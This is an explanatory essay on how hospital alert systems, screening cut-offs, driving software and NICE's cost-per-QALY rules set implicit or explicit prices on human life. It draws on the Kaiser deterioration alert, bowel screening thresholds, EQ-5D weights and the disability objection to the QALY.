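# How deployed algorithms trade money against human life

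## How software comes to put a price on life

Hospitals, insurers, health services and carmakers use software to decide who gets extra care, which treatments to fund, how long to pay for a nursing stay and when a car should brake. Each of these decisions uses money, staff time or convenience to lower somebody's risk of death. The software contains a life-cost parameter, which is any number or design choice that fixes how much money, time or convenience the operator gives up to lower that risk. It is sometimes a published sum of money, but more often a cut-off or a weight that nobody involved would call a price.

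Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, for example, built a program called Advance Alert Monitor for patients on its ordinary wards. Every hour, the program uses each patient's laboratory results, vital signs and medical history to estimate the chance that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. When that chance reaches 8%, a nurse working remotely reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. Below 8%, the program sends no alert, and the patient gets the usual ward care.

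Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, followed the program as it spread through 19 of the hospitals. Among patients whose score crossed the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals running the program, against 20.4% at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the gap was 3.8 percentage points, or about 520 deaths avoided a year (95% confidence interval 209 to 831). The study used a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the gap, and they could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture contributed to it.

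At the 8% cut-off, the program catches 49% of coming emergencies and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A lower cut-off would catch more emergencies but use more nursing hours. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two pilot hospitals prepared. A work group on "workload and threshold" looked at what different cut-offs would mean for staff, and the team agreed on 8% before the launch. At that level, clinicians had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case, which they found acceptable. Stanford's workflow for a similar tool sets the cut-off at a 20% chance of deterioration in the next 6 to 18 hours. The time windows differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but evidently no single cut-off is medically required.

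A life-cost parameter is explicit if somebody has written it down as a price or an exchange rate, such as pounds per year of healthy life. It is implicit if it works as a price but nobody has stated it as one, as with Kaiser's 8%.

Explicit parameters for the value of life usually come in one of two units. One is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million.

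A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs.

### Where the number sits

An auditor who wants to find the life-cost parameter in a system has about six places to look.

- A stated price. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, compares a treatment's cost per QALY gained with a published threshold.
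- An alert threshold, like Kaiser's.
- A weight in a cost function. Driving software has a planner, the part that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and the planner scores each candidate action with a formula. Collision risk, delay and passenger discomfort each get a weight, and the lowest total wins. Raise the weight on risk relative to the weight on delay and the car slows down sooner.
- A training target, meaning the quantity a predictive model learns to predict. This is the easiest one to overlook, since it leaves no visible number behind: the developers of one American risk score trained it to predict patients' future costs, and health systems then used it to choose who got extra help.
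- A fixed limit, such as a cap on procedures per year, a maximum tolerated collision risk, or the built-in delay before hard braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
- A payment contract around the tool. If a company reviews claims for an insurer and keeps a share of whatever the insurer does not pay out, it has a reason to choose a stingier cut-off, and no reading of the source code would turn that reason up.

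Only the stated price is in units that a reader can compare with anything else. Simple algebra can convert an alert threshold into such units.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that acting costs C each time, whether or not the alarm is a true one. The bad event is really on its way with probability p. In those true cases acting lowers the chance of death by r, and in false alarms it changes nothing. One action then averts p × r deaths on average. If a death averted is worth V, acting pays when

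p × r × V > C

Now take an operator who acts on every patient above some cut-off p* and on none below it. That is the right policy for somebody whose V makes the two sides exactly equal at p*. Setting them equal and solving for V gives

V = C / (p* × r)

This V is the implied price: the money value per death averted at which the algorithm's actual choice would break even.

Suppose a review costs $100 and lowers the chance of death by 4 percentage points for a patient who has the condition. If the software flags patients with at least a 5% chance of having it, reviewing a patient at that threshold averts an average of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 deaths. It therefore takes 500 such reviews to avert one death, for an implied price of $50,000. At a threshold of 1%, it takes 2,500 reviews, and the implied price is $250,000. A lower threshold implies a higher price on life because the operator is willing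 to pay for reviews of patients at lower risk.

Doctors worked out this reasoning long before hospitals had the software. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs for a physician who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. If the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, the physician should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher one, the physician should treat without waiting for a test. The simplest version has no test. Treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a net harm H to one who does not, so the physician should treat when the probability exceeds H / (H + B). The break-even rule applies the same formula to money. A false alarm wastes C, so H = C. A true alarm also costs C but gains r × V, so B = r × V − C. The formula then reduces to C / (r × V), the threshold in the rule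 above.

A risk threshold can also be set without using money. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The example scores each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 when doctors miss a cancer, 15 when they catch it, 5 when they operate on a benign tumour and 0 when they leave a benign tumour alone. Catching a cancer therefore prevents 80 percentage points of harm and a needless operation adds 5, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold the model catches 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the benign tumours.

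A statistician might instead choose the cut-off that gives the fewest errors in the data, which is 31%. At that cut-off, the model catches 88% of the cancers. Minimising errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which hardly any patient would accept. Wynants and colleagues point out that researchers who choose thresholds this way often do not notice that they have assumed anything about how harmful each error is, so an implicit parameter can get into a system without anyone having thought about the trade.

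Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, worked in the other direction, from the cut-off to the values it implies. They assumed that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative, and they used that weighting to score prediction models. Their measure, net benefit, takes the share of true positives and subtracts the share of false positives multiplied by p* / (1 − p*), where p* is the cut-off. The same ratio turns any cut-off into an exchange rate. Kaiser's 8% has odds of 8 to 92, so one true positive is worth about 11.5 false positives. At Stanford's 20%, it is worth four.

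Converting false alarms into dollars requires values for C and r. The Kaiser study's 3.8 points are the fall in deaths per patient who triggered an alert, whether the alarm was true or false. That figure is already p × r, averaged over everyone above the threshold, so dividing by 8% again would give a price more than twelve times too high. If each alert cost $1,000, an invented figure to cover the nurses and the care that follows, the program would avert a death for about $26,000. That is an average over all alerted patients, but the threshold's implied price depends on the patient at exactly 8%, who probably gains less than the typical patient above it, so that price would probably be higher.

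If about one alert in 11 is a true case, as in the pilot, then a 3.8-point fall across all alerts requires r to be around 40 points. A nurse's phone call would have to save about two in five of the patients who were really deteriorating. This calculation is rough because the pilot and the rollout ran differently, but it is more likely that some of the benefit went to patients whose crisis was more than 12 hours away, or that the program did not cause the whole gap.

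Negligence law in the United States contains the same inequality. Under the "Hand formula", a person who skips a precaution may be liable if the burden of taking it was smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this test to driverless cars. In its example, a child chases a ball into a quiet street and a speeding car fails to slow down. The paper sets the burden of stopping at 28,000 and the expected loss at 1,162,965, so under the test the car should have stopped. The loss calculation uses $1,869,000 for a fatal injury, which is the average economic cost of a fatal crash injury and not a VSL. The result would be the same without any figure for the child's death, because the less severe outcomes in the paper's table, weighted by their probabilities, already add up to 41,565,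 which is more than the burden of stopping.

### Does every algorithm have a price?

An engineer might well object that a safety rule is a limit, not a trade. A planner with a cap on collision risk discards every path above the cap and then picks the quickest of the rest. On this view, the planner never weighs minutes against lives, so saying that it puts a price on life attributes an economist's reasoning to a program that does not use it.

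Any limit on risk above zero has a shadow price, which is the cost saved by loosening the limit by one unit. A limit of zero avoids this, but a car could meet it only by staying parked. In an invented example, a designer caps the risk of a fatal crash at 2 in 10 million per trip. Reducing the risk to that level from 3 in 10 million added 36 seconds to the average trip. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that is 20 cents to remove a 1-in-10-million chance of a death, or $2 million per death averted. Reducing the risk further, to 1 in 10 million, would add another three minutes, which is a dollar a trip, or $10 million per death averted. By stopping at 2 in 10 million, the designer has put a price on a life somewhere between $2 million and $10 million, even if nobody calculated it.

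This seems right, but the objection still has some force. A limit has a shadow price only when it binds. On an empty road, the quickest legal path may already carry far less risk than the cap allows, so loosening the cap would save no time. The price also changes with traffic, since the same cap may delay the car by a few seconds on one street and ten minutes on the next. Fixed weights on collision risk and delay give one exchange rate wherever the car drives, while a cap produces many. An algorithm that gives up any safety for something else therefore has at least one price, and possibly a great many, which is a slightly weaker claim than the slogan.

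Modelling of bowel cancer screening in England shows how the supply of colonoscopies can change the best screening rule even when the explicit price of life stays the same. The algorithm is very simple. People post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it, and anyone above a cut-off is invited for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening* (Whyte, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) modelled 60,221 versions of such a programme and valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £20,000 throughout. With unlimited colonoscopies, the best version was the most intensive one tried, a test every year from age 50 to 74 with a cut-off of 20 micrograms of blood per gram. With 50,000 colonoscopies a year, the best was a test every two years from age 51 to 65 with a cut-off of 161 micrograms.

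England started in 2019 with a cut-off of 120 and in 2026 began lowering it to 80, the level Scotland has always used. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the change will be phased in until March 2028 so that screening centres can recruit staff. The decision is based on projections for six possible cut-offs in Whyte and Sun's *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test* (2025). The differences between the projections for neighbouring cut-offs show how many more procedures each step down requires.

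| Change in cut-off (micrograms per gram) | Extra follow-up procedures a year | Fewer bowel cancer deaths a year | Procedures per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 100 | 20,151 | 388 | 52 |
| 100 to 80 | 27,839 | 479 | 58 |
| 80 to 60 | 42,373 | 619 | 68 |
| 60 to 40 | 78,311 | 857 | 91 |
| 40 to 20 | 208,753 | 1,363 | 153 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the procedures are those expected for 2025, while the deaths are for a programme that has run for about 25 years, when fewer people will test positive. Still, each further step adds less safety per procedure, as the theory predicts. Whyte and Sun also expect the procedures added by moving from 120 to 80 to cause about 31 more bowel perforations and 18 more serious bleeds a year, so C includes harm to patients as well as money.

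If each procedure costs £1,000, again an invented round figure, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 would cost about £42 million a year and save about £24 million in cancer treatment, for a gain of 2,281 QALYs. Keeping the cut-off at 80 therefore implies a price of roughly £8,300 per QALY, well below the £20,000 that Whyte and colleagues used. If these figures are anywhere near right, the English programme is turning down years of life that are good value by its own advisers' yardstick, probably because there are not enough people to do the colonoscopies.

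NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) puts the benefit of the move to 80 at £32 million a year. That matches the £31.76 million drop in cancer management costs in Whyte and Sun's model, which does not include the cost of the extra procedures. If each procedure costs more than about £660, the change costs more than it saves, though it may still be well worth the money for the life and health gained.

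### What an implied price leaves open

The implied price depends on guesses about C and r, and is only as reliable as those guesses. In the worked example, a review costs $100 and the threshold is 5%. If the review regularly leads to $2,000 worth of further care, the implied price rises from $50,000 to $1 million. Halving r would double it to $2 million. Someone who wants to make a hospital look callous or extravagant can therefore easily choose inputs that do so.

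The probability can also be wrong. The break-even rule is accurate only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates. If patients with a score of 5% actually have a 2.5% risk of deteriorating, the operator is paying $100,000 per death averted while believing it is paying $50,000.

The effect of acting is usually the hardest number to find. Escobar and colleagues mention a randomised trial of automated alerts that shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths in hospital, and a study of another warning score that ward nurses largely ignored. With r at zero, the formula returns an infinite price because the hospitals spent money on an alarm that, so far as the studies could detect, saved no one, not because anyone there valued life infinitely. A very high implied price can therefore result from either a generous operator or a useless tool, and the price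 alone is not enough to tell which.

One threshold can also imply several prices at once. The national guideline on suspected cancer for England and Wales generally recommends an urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry a 3% risk of cancer, a threshold that clinical consensus lowered from 5% in 2015. In *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) object that a single percentage covers investigations with very different costs and harms. As an example with invented costs and benefits, suppose that acting on a true case lowers the chance of death by 10 percentage points whatever the cancer. The 3% threshold then implies a price of about £17,000 per death averted if the investigation is a £50 X-ray and £267,000 if it is an £800 endoscopy, though probably nobody values a patient's life at both amounts.

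Nicholson and colleagues also show how easily an analyst can put the wrong p into the formula. Doctors use a blood marker, CA125, to look for ovarian cancer, with a cut-off of 35 units per millilitre. The risk is 9% among all women above the cut-off, but about 1% for a woman exactly at 35. The implied price depends on the risk at the cut-off, so an analyst who uses 9% gets a price about a ninth of the correct one. The implied price also varies with age. At a reading of 38, a 45-year-old has a 0.6% risk and a 70-year-old a 3.1% risk, so a cut-off that sends both for tests implies a price per death averted five times as high for the younger woman. That difference might be defensible, because she stands to lose more years of life, but a cut-off on a blood marker is an odd way to decide it.

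Finally, the price implied by what a system does is little evidence of what anyone intended. For example, the Kaiser team's checklist for hospitals preparing to switch the program on included deciding how many alerts per day would be an acceptable burden on clinicians. After the pilot, the business case for the remaining 19 hospitals included a formal budget request for properly staffed rapid-response teams. Staffing decisions of that kind probably set the price of a life on those wards, if anything did.

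## Published prices for health: cost per QALY

Unlike Kaiser's 8%, NICE's price for a QALY is public. Since April 2026, a new medicine has normally had to provide one QALY for every £25,000 to £35,000 it adds to the English health service's costs, up from £20,000 to £30,000. But using that price requires deciding how many QALYs a treatment brings, which depends on a table of health weights that gets far less attention than the price.

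### Where the weights come from

NICE prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate themselves from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems) on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The answers form a five-digit profile, so 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state the questionnaire can describe. A scoring table called a value set converts the profile into a single weight. For each problem, the table subtracts an amount from 1 that depends on the type of problem and its level (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026).

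The sizes of those deductions come from time trade-off interviews with the general public. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, which used this method for a severe skin disease, describes the procedure. The interviewer asks whether the participant would rather live for 10 years in a given state of ill health and then die, or live for a shorter time, t, in full health. The interviewer varies t until the participant cannot choose. The weight is t divided by 10, so somebody who would accept 6 healthy years in place of 10 years with the condition gives it a weight of 0.6. States that people consider worse than death get negative weights, which are measured with a modified version of the task.

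The current UK weights come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), a study led by Donna Rowen of the University of Sheffield. Her team interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video call, and each of them valued 10 health states. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and the team used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. The worst state scores −0.567, so a year in it counts as a loss of more than half a QALY.

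The previous UK weights dated from the 1990s and were based on an older questionnaire with three levels per question. NICE switched to the new ones on 27 August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) notes that critics still question both the modelling of untested health states and the practice of adding up different people's answers as if they were on a common scale. There is no outside standard to check the weights against. They record what a sample of the public said about illnesses they were asked to imagine, and a different sample or interview would have produced somewhat different numbers.

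### From weights to a decision

Suppose that patients on existing care live for three years at a weight of 0.6 and cost £10,000 each. On a new drug they live for five years at the same weight and cost £40,000. Existing care brings 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 QALYs and the new drug brings 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. The drug therefore adds 1.2 QALYs for an extra £30,000, and its cost per QALY gained is

£30,000 / 1.2 = £25,000

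Without the comparison to existing care, the drug would look like better value than it is. Dividing its whole £40,000 cost by all 3.0 QALYs would give £13,333 per QALY, but the patient would have had 1.8 of those QALYs anyway.

NICE normally discounts both costs and health gains by 3.5% for each year they lie in the future. If the NHS pays the £30,000 today but the extra years arrive a decade from now, the 1.2 QALYs shrink to about 0.85 and the cost per QALY rises to about £35,300. For some treatments that restore people to nearly full health for a long time, NICE can use 1.5% instead, and at that rate the same drug would cost about £29,000 per QALY. So the discount rate, like the threshold, affects how much the NHS will pay for health, and for preventive treatments it may well matter more.

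A committee makes the final decision. If the cost per QALY is below the range, it will normally recommend the treatment. Within the range, it also considers how certain the estimate is and whether the QALY calculation leaves out any benefit. The further the cost is above the range, the stronger the company's case must be. The example drug, at £25,000 per QALY, was in the middle of the old range and needed something else in its favour. It is now at the bottom of the new range and would probably be recommended on cost alone.

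NICE also pays more for some patients' QALYs than for others'. If a disease takes away a large part of the healthy life people could otherwise expect, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) sets out two tests for choosing the weight. The absolute test counts the future QALYs a patient loses to the disease under current care, with cut-offs of 12 for the lower weight and 18 for the higher. The proportional test measures the share of future QALYs lost. Its cut-offs are 85% and 95%, according to a table by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation that the drug industry founded. NICE uses whichever test gives the higher weight.

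For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies have few patients to recover their costs from and little evidence to offer. The government did not change that range in 2026. The table shows how much extra the NHS might pay for the same 1.2 QALYs under each rule. It treats the severity weights as a higher threshold.

| Rule | Range per unweighted QALY | Extra cost of 1.2 QALYs at the top of the range |
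|---|---|---|
| Standard, before April 2026 | £20,000 to £30,000 | £36,000 |
| Standard, from April 2026 | £25,000 to £35,000 | £42,000 |
| New range with 1.2 severity weight | £30,000 to £42,000 | £50,400 |
| New range with 1.7 severity weight | £42,500 to £59,500 | £71,400 |
| Ultra-rare disease | £100,000 to £300,000 | £360,000 |

The weight changes sharply between these rows. A patient who could expect 20 QALYs without the disease and 2 with it loses 18, so the weight is 1.7. If current care gave that patient 2.1 QALYs instead of 2, the loss would be 17.9 and the weight would drop to 1.2. That 0.1 QALY difference would cut the most the NHS normally pays from £59,500 to £42,000 per QALY. When the government consulted on the threshold, many respondents complained about an even bigger "cliff edge" between the standard range and the ultra-rare one.

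### How the price went up

The standard range had stood since NICE's early years, and no new estimate of the value of health seems to have prompted the change. The government announced it on 1 December 2025 alongside a trade deal with the United States. According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, Britain agreed to raise medicines spending from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP, and British drug exports to the US would face no tariff for at least three years. OHE welcomed a formal way of changing the threshold but asked whether the new figures were based on any evidence.

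Ministers first had to give themselves the power to set NICE's cost-per-QALY threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 203 people and organisations answered its consultation. Many feared political interference, and 76% opposed letting NICE skip consultation on changes that ministers had ordered. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments and that elected politicians should decide this. That argument seems fair but incomplete. The department did not quantify any costs or benefits in its impact assessment, reasoning that the effects would come from a later order to NICE and not from the power to give one.

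The power lets ministers set only the threshold, which is the price of a QALY. NICE still controls the discount rate, the severity weights and the choice of value set, all of which affect how many QALYs a treatment is counted as providing.

NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommends about 70, or 91% of those it evaluates. If a drug already under appraisal had failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, NICE (2026) would pause the appraisal, wait for the government's order and then add £5,000 to the highest cost per QALY the committee had been willing to accept, without further discussion. For example, a limit of £22,000 for a drug with weak evidence would become £27,000. NICE does not routinely reopen older rejections.

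Three to five medicines is a small return if the extra bill really is the £3 billion mentioned in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Presumably much of the money would go on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway. A company whose drug adds 1.2 QALYs can charge £6,000 more per patient and stay just as far below the top of the range as before. NICE anticipated in its transition plan that companies might delay their appraisals to get the new threshold, since it can affect the price.

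### The quieter change in August

The switch to new health weights may matter more than the new threshold for some patients. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reran the economic models from 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights, changing nothing else. For 17 cancer decisions, the median cost per QALY fell by 12%. For 11 decisions on treatments that improved life without lengthening it, such as drugs for migraine and psoriasis, the median rose by 59%.

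The new weights are mostly higher and closer together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the weight for a bad state rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and the weight for a good one from 0.70 to 0.78. A drug that adds a year of life in the good state is now credited with 0.78 QALYs instead of 0.70, but a drug that moves a patient from the bad state to the good one for a year is credited with 0.23 instead of 0.30. Gains of the second kind are smaller partly because the old table subtracted an extra 0.269 if a patient had an extreme problem of any kind. A drug that removed a patient's last extreme problem also removed that deduction, which the new table doesn't have.

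With the two changes combined, a typical quality-of-life treatment that cost £20,000 per QALY under the old weights now costs about £31,800. This moves it from the bottom of the old range to the upper part of the new one, despite a threshold increase that was meant to make approval easier. A cancer drug that would have cost £39,800 per QALY under the old weights now costs £35,000.

These are medians from small groups, and Biz and colleagues had to publish results without the confidential discounts that the NHS gets. NICE points out that most of the quality-of-life treatments brought very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring them back under the threshold, and it does not expect a significant loss of access. But *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the drug industry's trade body reviewed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access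 to some medicines.

### What the NHS gives up

A threshold can represent how much society values health, or it can estimate what the same money would achieve elsewhere in the NHS. When the budget is fixed, the second determines whether funding a new drug makes the population healthier. If other services produce a QALY for £13,000, then buying one for £25,000 means giving up almost two QALYs elsewhere.

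That £13,000 is roughly the central estimate, £12,936 per QALY, in *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), by Karl Claxton, a health economist at York, and colleagues. They compared spending and deaths across the local bodies that then bought care for the NHS, one disease area at a time. Sicker places get more money and also have more deaths, so to isolate the effect of spending, they used local characteristics that should affect spending without directly affecting deaths. They estimated how many years of life an extra pound saved, then converted those years into QALYs using data on how much each disease harms quality of life.

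At that rate, the £30,000 for the drug in the example would have produced 2.3 QALYs in other services, compared with 1.2 from the drug. A committee that follows the published rule would therefore leave NHS patients as a group about 1.1 QALYs worse off each time, though nobody could name the people who lost out. NICE does not know which services shrink when it approves a drug.

The main weakness is the conversion from deaths to QALYs. Much of what the NHS does, in mental health or hip surgery for example, barely affects death rates, so Claxton and colleagues had to assume that spending relieves suffering in proportion to its effect on mortality, or apply effects from other disease areas. Economists at OHE criticised these assumptions when an earlier version came out in 2013. They also doubted that differences between areas reveal what a manager cuts when a new drug arrives. Both objections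 are reasonable, but they make the figure uncertain without showing that it is too low. Lomas, Martin and Claxton later repeated the exercise for ten financial years in *Estimating the Marginal Productivity of the English National Health Service from 2003 to 2012* (2019) and got between about £5,000 and £15,000 per QALY.

Naci and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to NICE's record in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20* (2024). They calculated that the drugs had added 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion, or about £20,000 each. At £15,000 per QALY, spending the same money on existing services would have added 5 million, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs. That result depends heavily on the £15,000 estimate, and the loss would disappear if the true figure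 were £20,000.

The health effects of the 2026 increase depend largely on where the money comes from. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the Treasury would need to fund the extra cost in full. New money would spare existing NHS services, but spending it on those services could still produce more health than spending it on higher drug prices. Claxton called for an impact assessment that takes account of the research. His team estimates that taking £3 billion from other care would lead to a loss of around 230,000 QALYs.

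### From a QALY to a prompt on a doctor's screen

NICE's price also influences software that contains no price. QRISK is a calculator that English general practices run on patients' records. It uses age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, postcode and various illnesses to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In its guideline on cardiovascular risk, NICE tells doctors to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when this risk is 10% or more. Before 2014 the cut-off was 20%.

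NICE halved the cut-off for offering statins, from a 20% risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years to 10%, after the patent on atorvastatin, a powerful statin, had run out and its price had collapsed. Its economic model weighed the cost of treating people at different levels of risk against the QALYs they would gain, and treatment at 10% was good value at £20,000 per QALY. Under the break-even rule, a cheaper pill lowers the cut-off. The same logic can be shown with invented figures, chosen to match the two real cut-offs. Suppose that statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, and that preventing one gains two QALYs, worth £40,000. Treating a patient with risk p is then worth p × 0.25 × £40,000, or p × £10,000. If ten years of pills and check-ups cost £2,000, treatment breaks even at a risk of 20%. If they cost £1,000, it breaks even at 10%.

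An auditor who read only QRISK's code would not find the price per QALY, because the code just calculates a probability. A guideline committee used that price in a spreadsheet to set the treatment threshold, a round percentage, and the doctor sees only the percentage.

That percentage also no longer reflects cost alone. Generic atorvastatin is now so cheap that a calculation based only on money would probably support a cut-off well below 10%. Side effects, doctors' workload and a reluctance to put millions of healthy people on a daily pill may explain some of the gap. Under the guideline, since 2023, doctors should not rule out a statin for a patient who wants one just because the patient's score is below 10%.

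In the invented example, raising the value of a QALY from £20,000 to £25,000 lowers the break-even risk from 10% to 8%. But NICE states that the new threshold range covers only technology appraisals, which mostly assess new medicines, and not clinical guidelines. NICE had proposed using the range in all its guidance, but the government has so far confirmed it only for appraisals. Ministers could not use the regulations to order the change for guidelines, because the final version confines their power to appraisals and the ultra-rare programme.

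The NHS can therefore now pay £5,000 more for a QALY from a new patented drug than for one from a statin, a screening test or a nurse. There is no health reason for this. If anything, prevention should get the higher price, given how cheaply some of it produces health. The August change to the health weights, however, does apply to guidelines, so NICE now measures the benefits of both kinds of care in the same units but values them at different prices.

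### The disability objection

Cheng and colleagues applied the new UK weights to a national health survey. Adults with a long-standing illness that limits their activities had an average weight of 0.686, and those without one had 0.956. A treatment that gave an average person from each group ten more years of life, without changing any underlying condition, would bring 6.86 QALYs to the first and 9.56 to the second. At £25,000 per QALY, the treatment would be worth £171,500 for the disabled person and £239,000 for the other.

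The objection is strong because the calculation contains no mistake. Better surveys would remove the gap only if they found that disability does not reduce quality of life. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in the 1980s: a person has the bad luck to be disabled, and then has a weaker claim to life-saving care because of it. Both people in the example stand to lose the rest of their lives, and it is hard to see why less of other people's money should be spent on saving the one who uses a ramp.

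The problem is worse because the weights come from members of the public, who imagine a condition and report how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. People who live with disabilities often rate their own lives much higher than outsiders do. The result is very hard to defend at the bottom of the scale. In the survey, 1.2% of adults living in ordinary households had a weight below zero. Taken literally, a negative weight means that keeping one of them alive for another year lowers the QALY total, whatever that person thinks about it.

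Defenders of the QALY reply that NICE decides whether a drug is worth buying for everyone with a given disease rather than ranking individual patients, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. This is true, but it does not answer the objection when the disease being treated is itself disabling. Each year of life with muscular dystrophy that a drug adds counts for fewer QALYs than an added year in good health, and everyone who would take the drug has the disability.

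The stronger reply is that low weights also make treating disability count for so much. If life with severe pain had a weight of 1, a drug that ended the pain would gain no QALYs and NICE would have no reason to pay for it. Raising the weights makes the value of extending life more equal, but it also reduces the value of relieving disability. The higher 2026 weights reduce the penalty on prolonging life in poor health, but NICE's equality assessment found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis could lose out because treatments for their conditions may look less cost-effective.

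One way to answer the objection about life extension is to weight added years differently from improvements in quality of life. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that appraises drug prices, publishes a second measure alongside the QALY, called equal value of life years gained. It gives every added year a weight of 0.851, about the average for the healthy population, whatever the patient's condition. Improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as usual. In the £30,000 example, the two added years would earn 1.7 units instead of 1.2, and the cost per unit would fall from £25,000 to about £17,600. But the measure gives an added year in agony the same credit as one in comfort, so a drug company gets nothing extra for making the added years better, which may matter a great deal to patients.

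NICE's severity weights help people who are dying young much more than people who live a long time with a disability. Multiplying by 1.7 would more than make up for a quality-of-life weight of 0.686, but the extra weight goes to people who lose most of their future health, and many disabled people do not. Someone with 40 years left at 0.686 instead of 0.956 loses 10.8 QALYs, or 28%. Both figures are below the cut-offs for extra weight, and discounting would reduce the 10.8 further.

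### American limits, and one company's cut-off

The objectors have mostly prevailed in American law. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly because its ranking of treatments drew on the public's views of life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but bars it from using research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as worth less than extending anyone else's.

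A disability-rights rule that took effect in July 2024 applies beyond Medicare, to organisations that receive money from the federal health department. They may not use a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability if doing so denies disabled people care or gives them worse access to it. The rule does not name the QALY or forbid researchers to calculate one. The House of Representatives passed a broader ban on QALYs in federal health programmes in February 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and the bill lapsed.

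The United States bars Medicare, its largest insurer, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold. It later signed a trade deal under which England raised its threshold. But US federal agencies do put explicit prices on deaths averted when they write safety rules, using the value of a statistical life.

The Medicare ban does not cover private employers' insurance. In August 2018 CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers, announced that its clients could exclude new drugs from their plans if the launch price exceeded $100,000 per QALY. CVS would use figures from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review and exempt drugs that the US regulator had designated as breakthrough therapies. It said the scheme was meant to press drug companies to launch at lower prices. Patient and disability groups objected at once, for the reasons above.

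The CVS scheme was much less flexible than NICE's range. A NICE committee hears from patients and doctors and can go above the threshold for a good reason, whereas a CVS client could adopt a cut-off and apply it to every qualifying drug. The cut-off was public, but a patient whose claim was refused at the pharmacy would have had little reason to connect the refusal with an economic model. The 2024 rule might now stop such a scheme, depending on whether the company running the plan receives federal money and how it uses the measure.

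The choice of measure could also decide whether a plan covers a drug. A drug that costs an extra $150,000 and adds two years at a weight of 0.6 comes to $125,000 per QALY, so a plan with the CVS cut-off could refuse to cover it. If the added years are weighted at 0.851 instead, the figure falls to about $88,000, and the plan would have to cover the drug.

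## The value of a statistical life in government models

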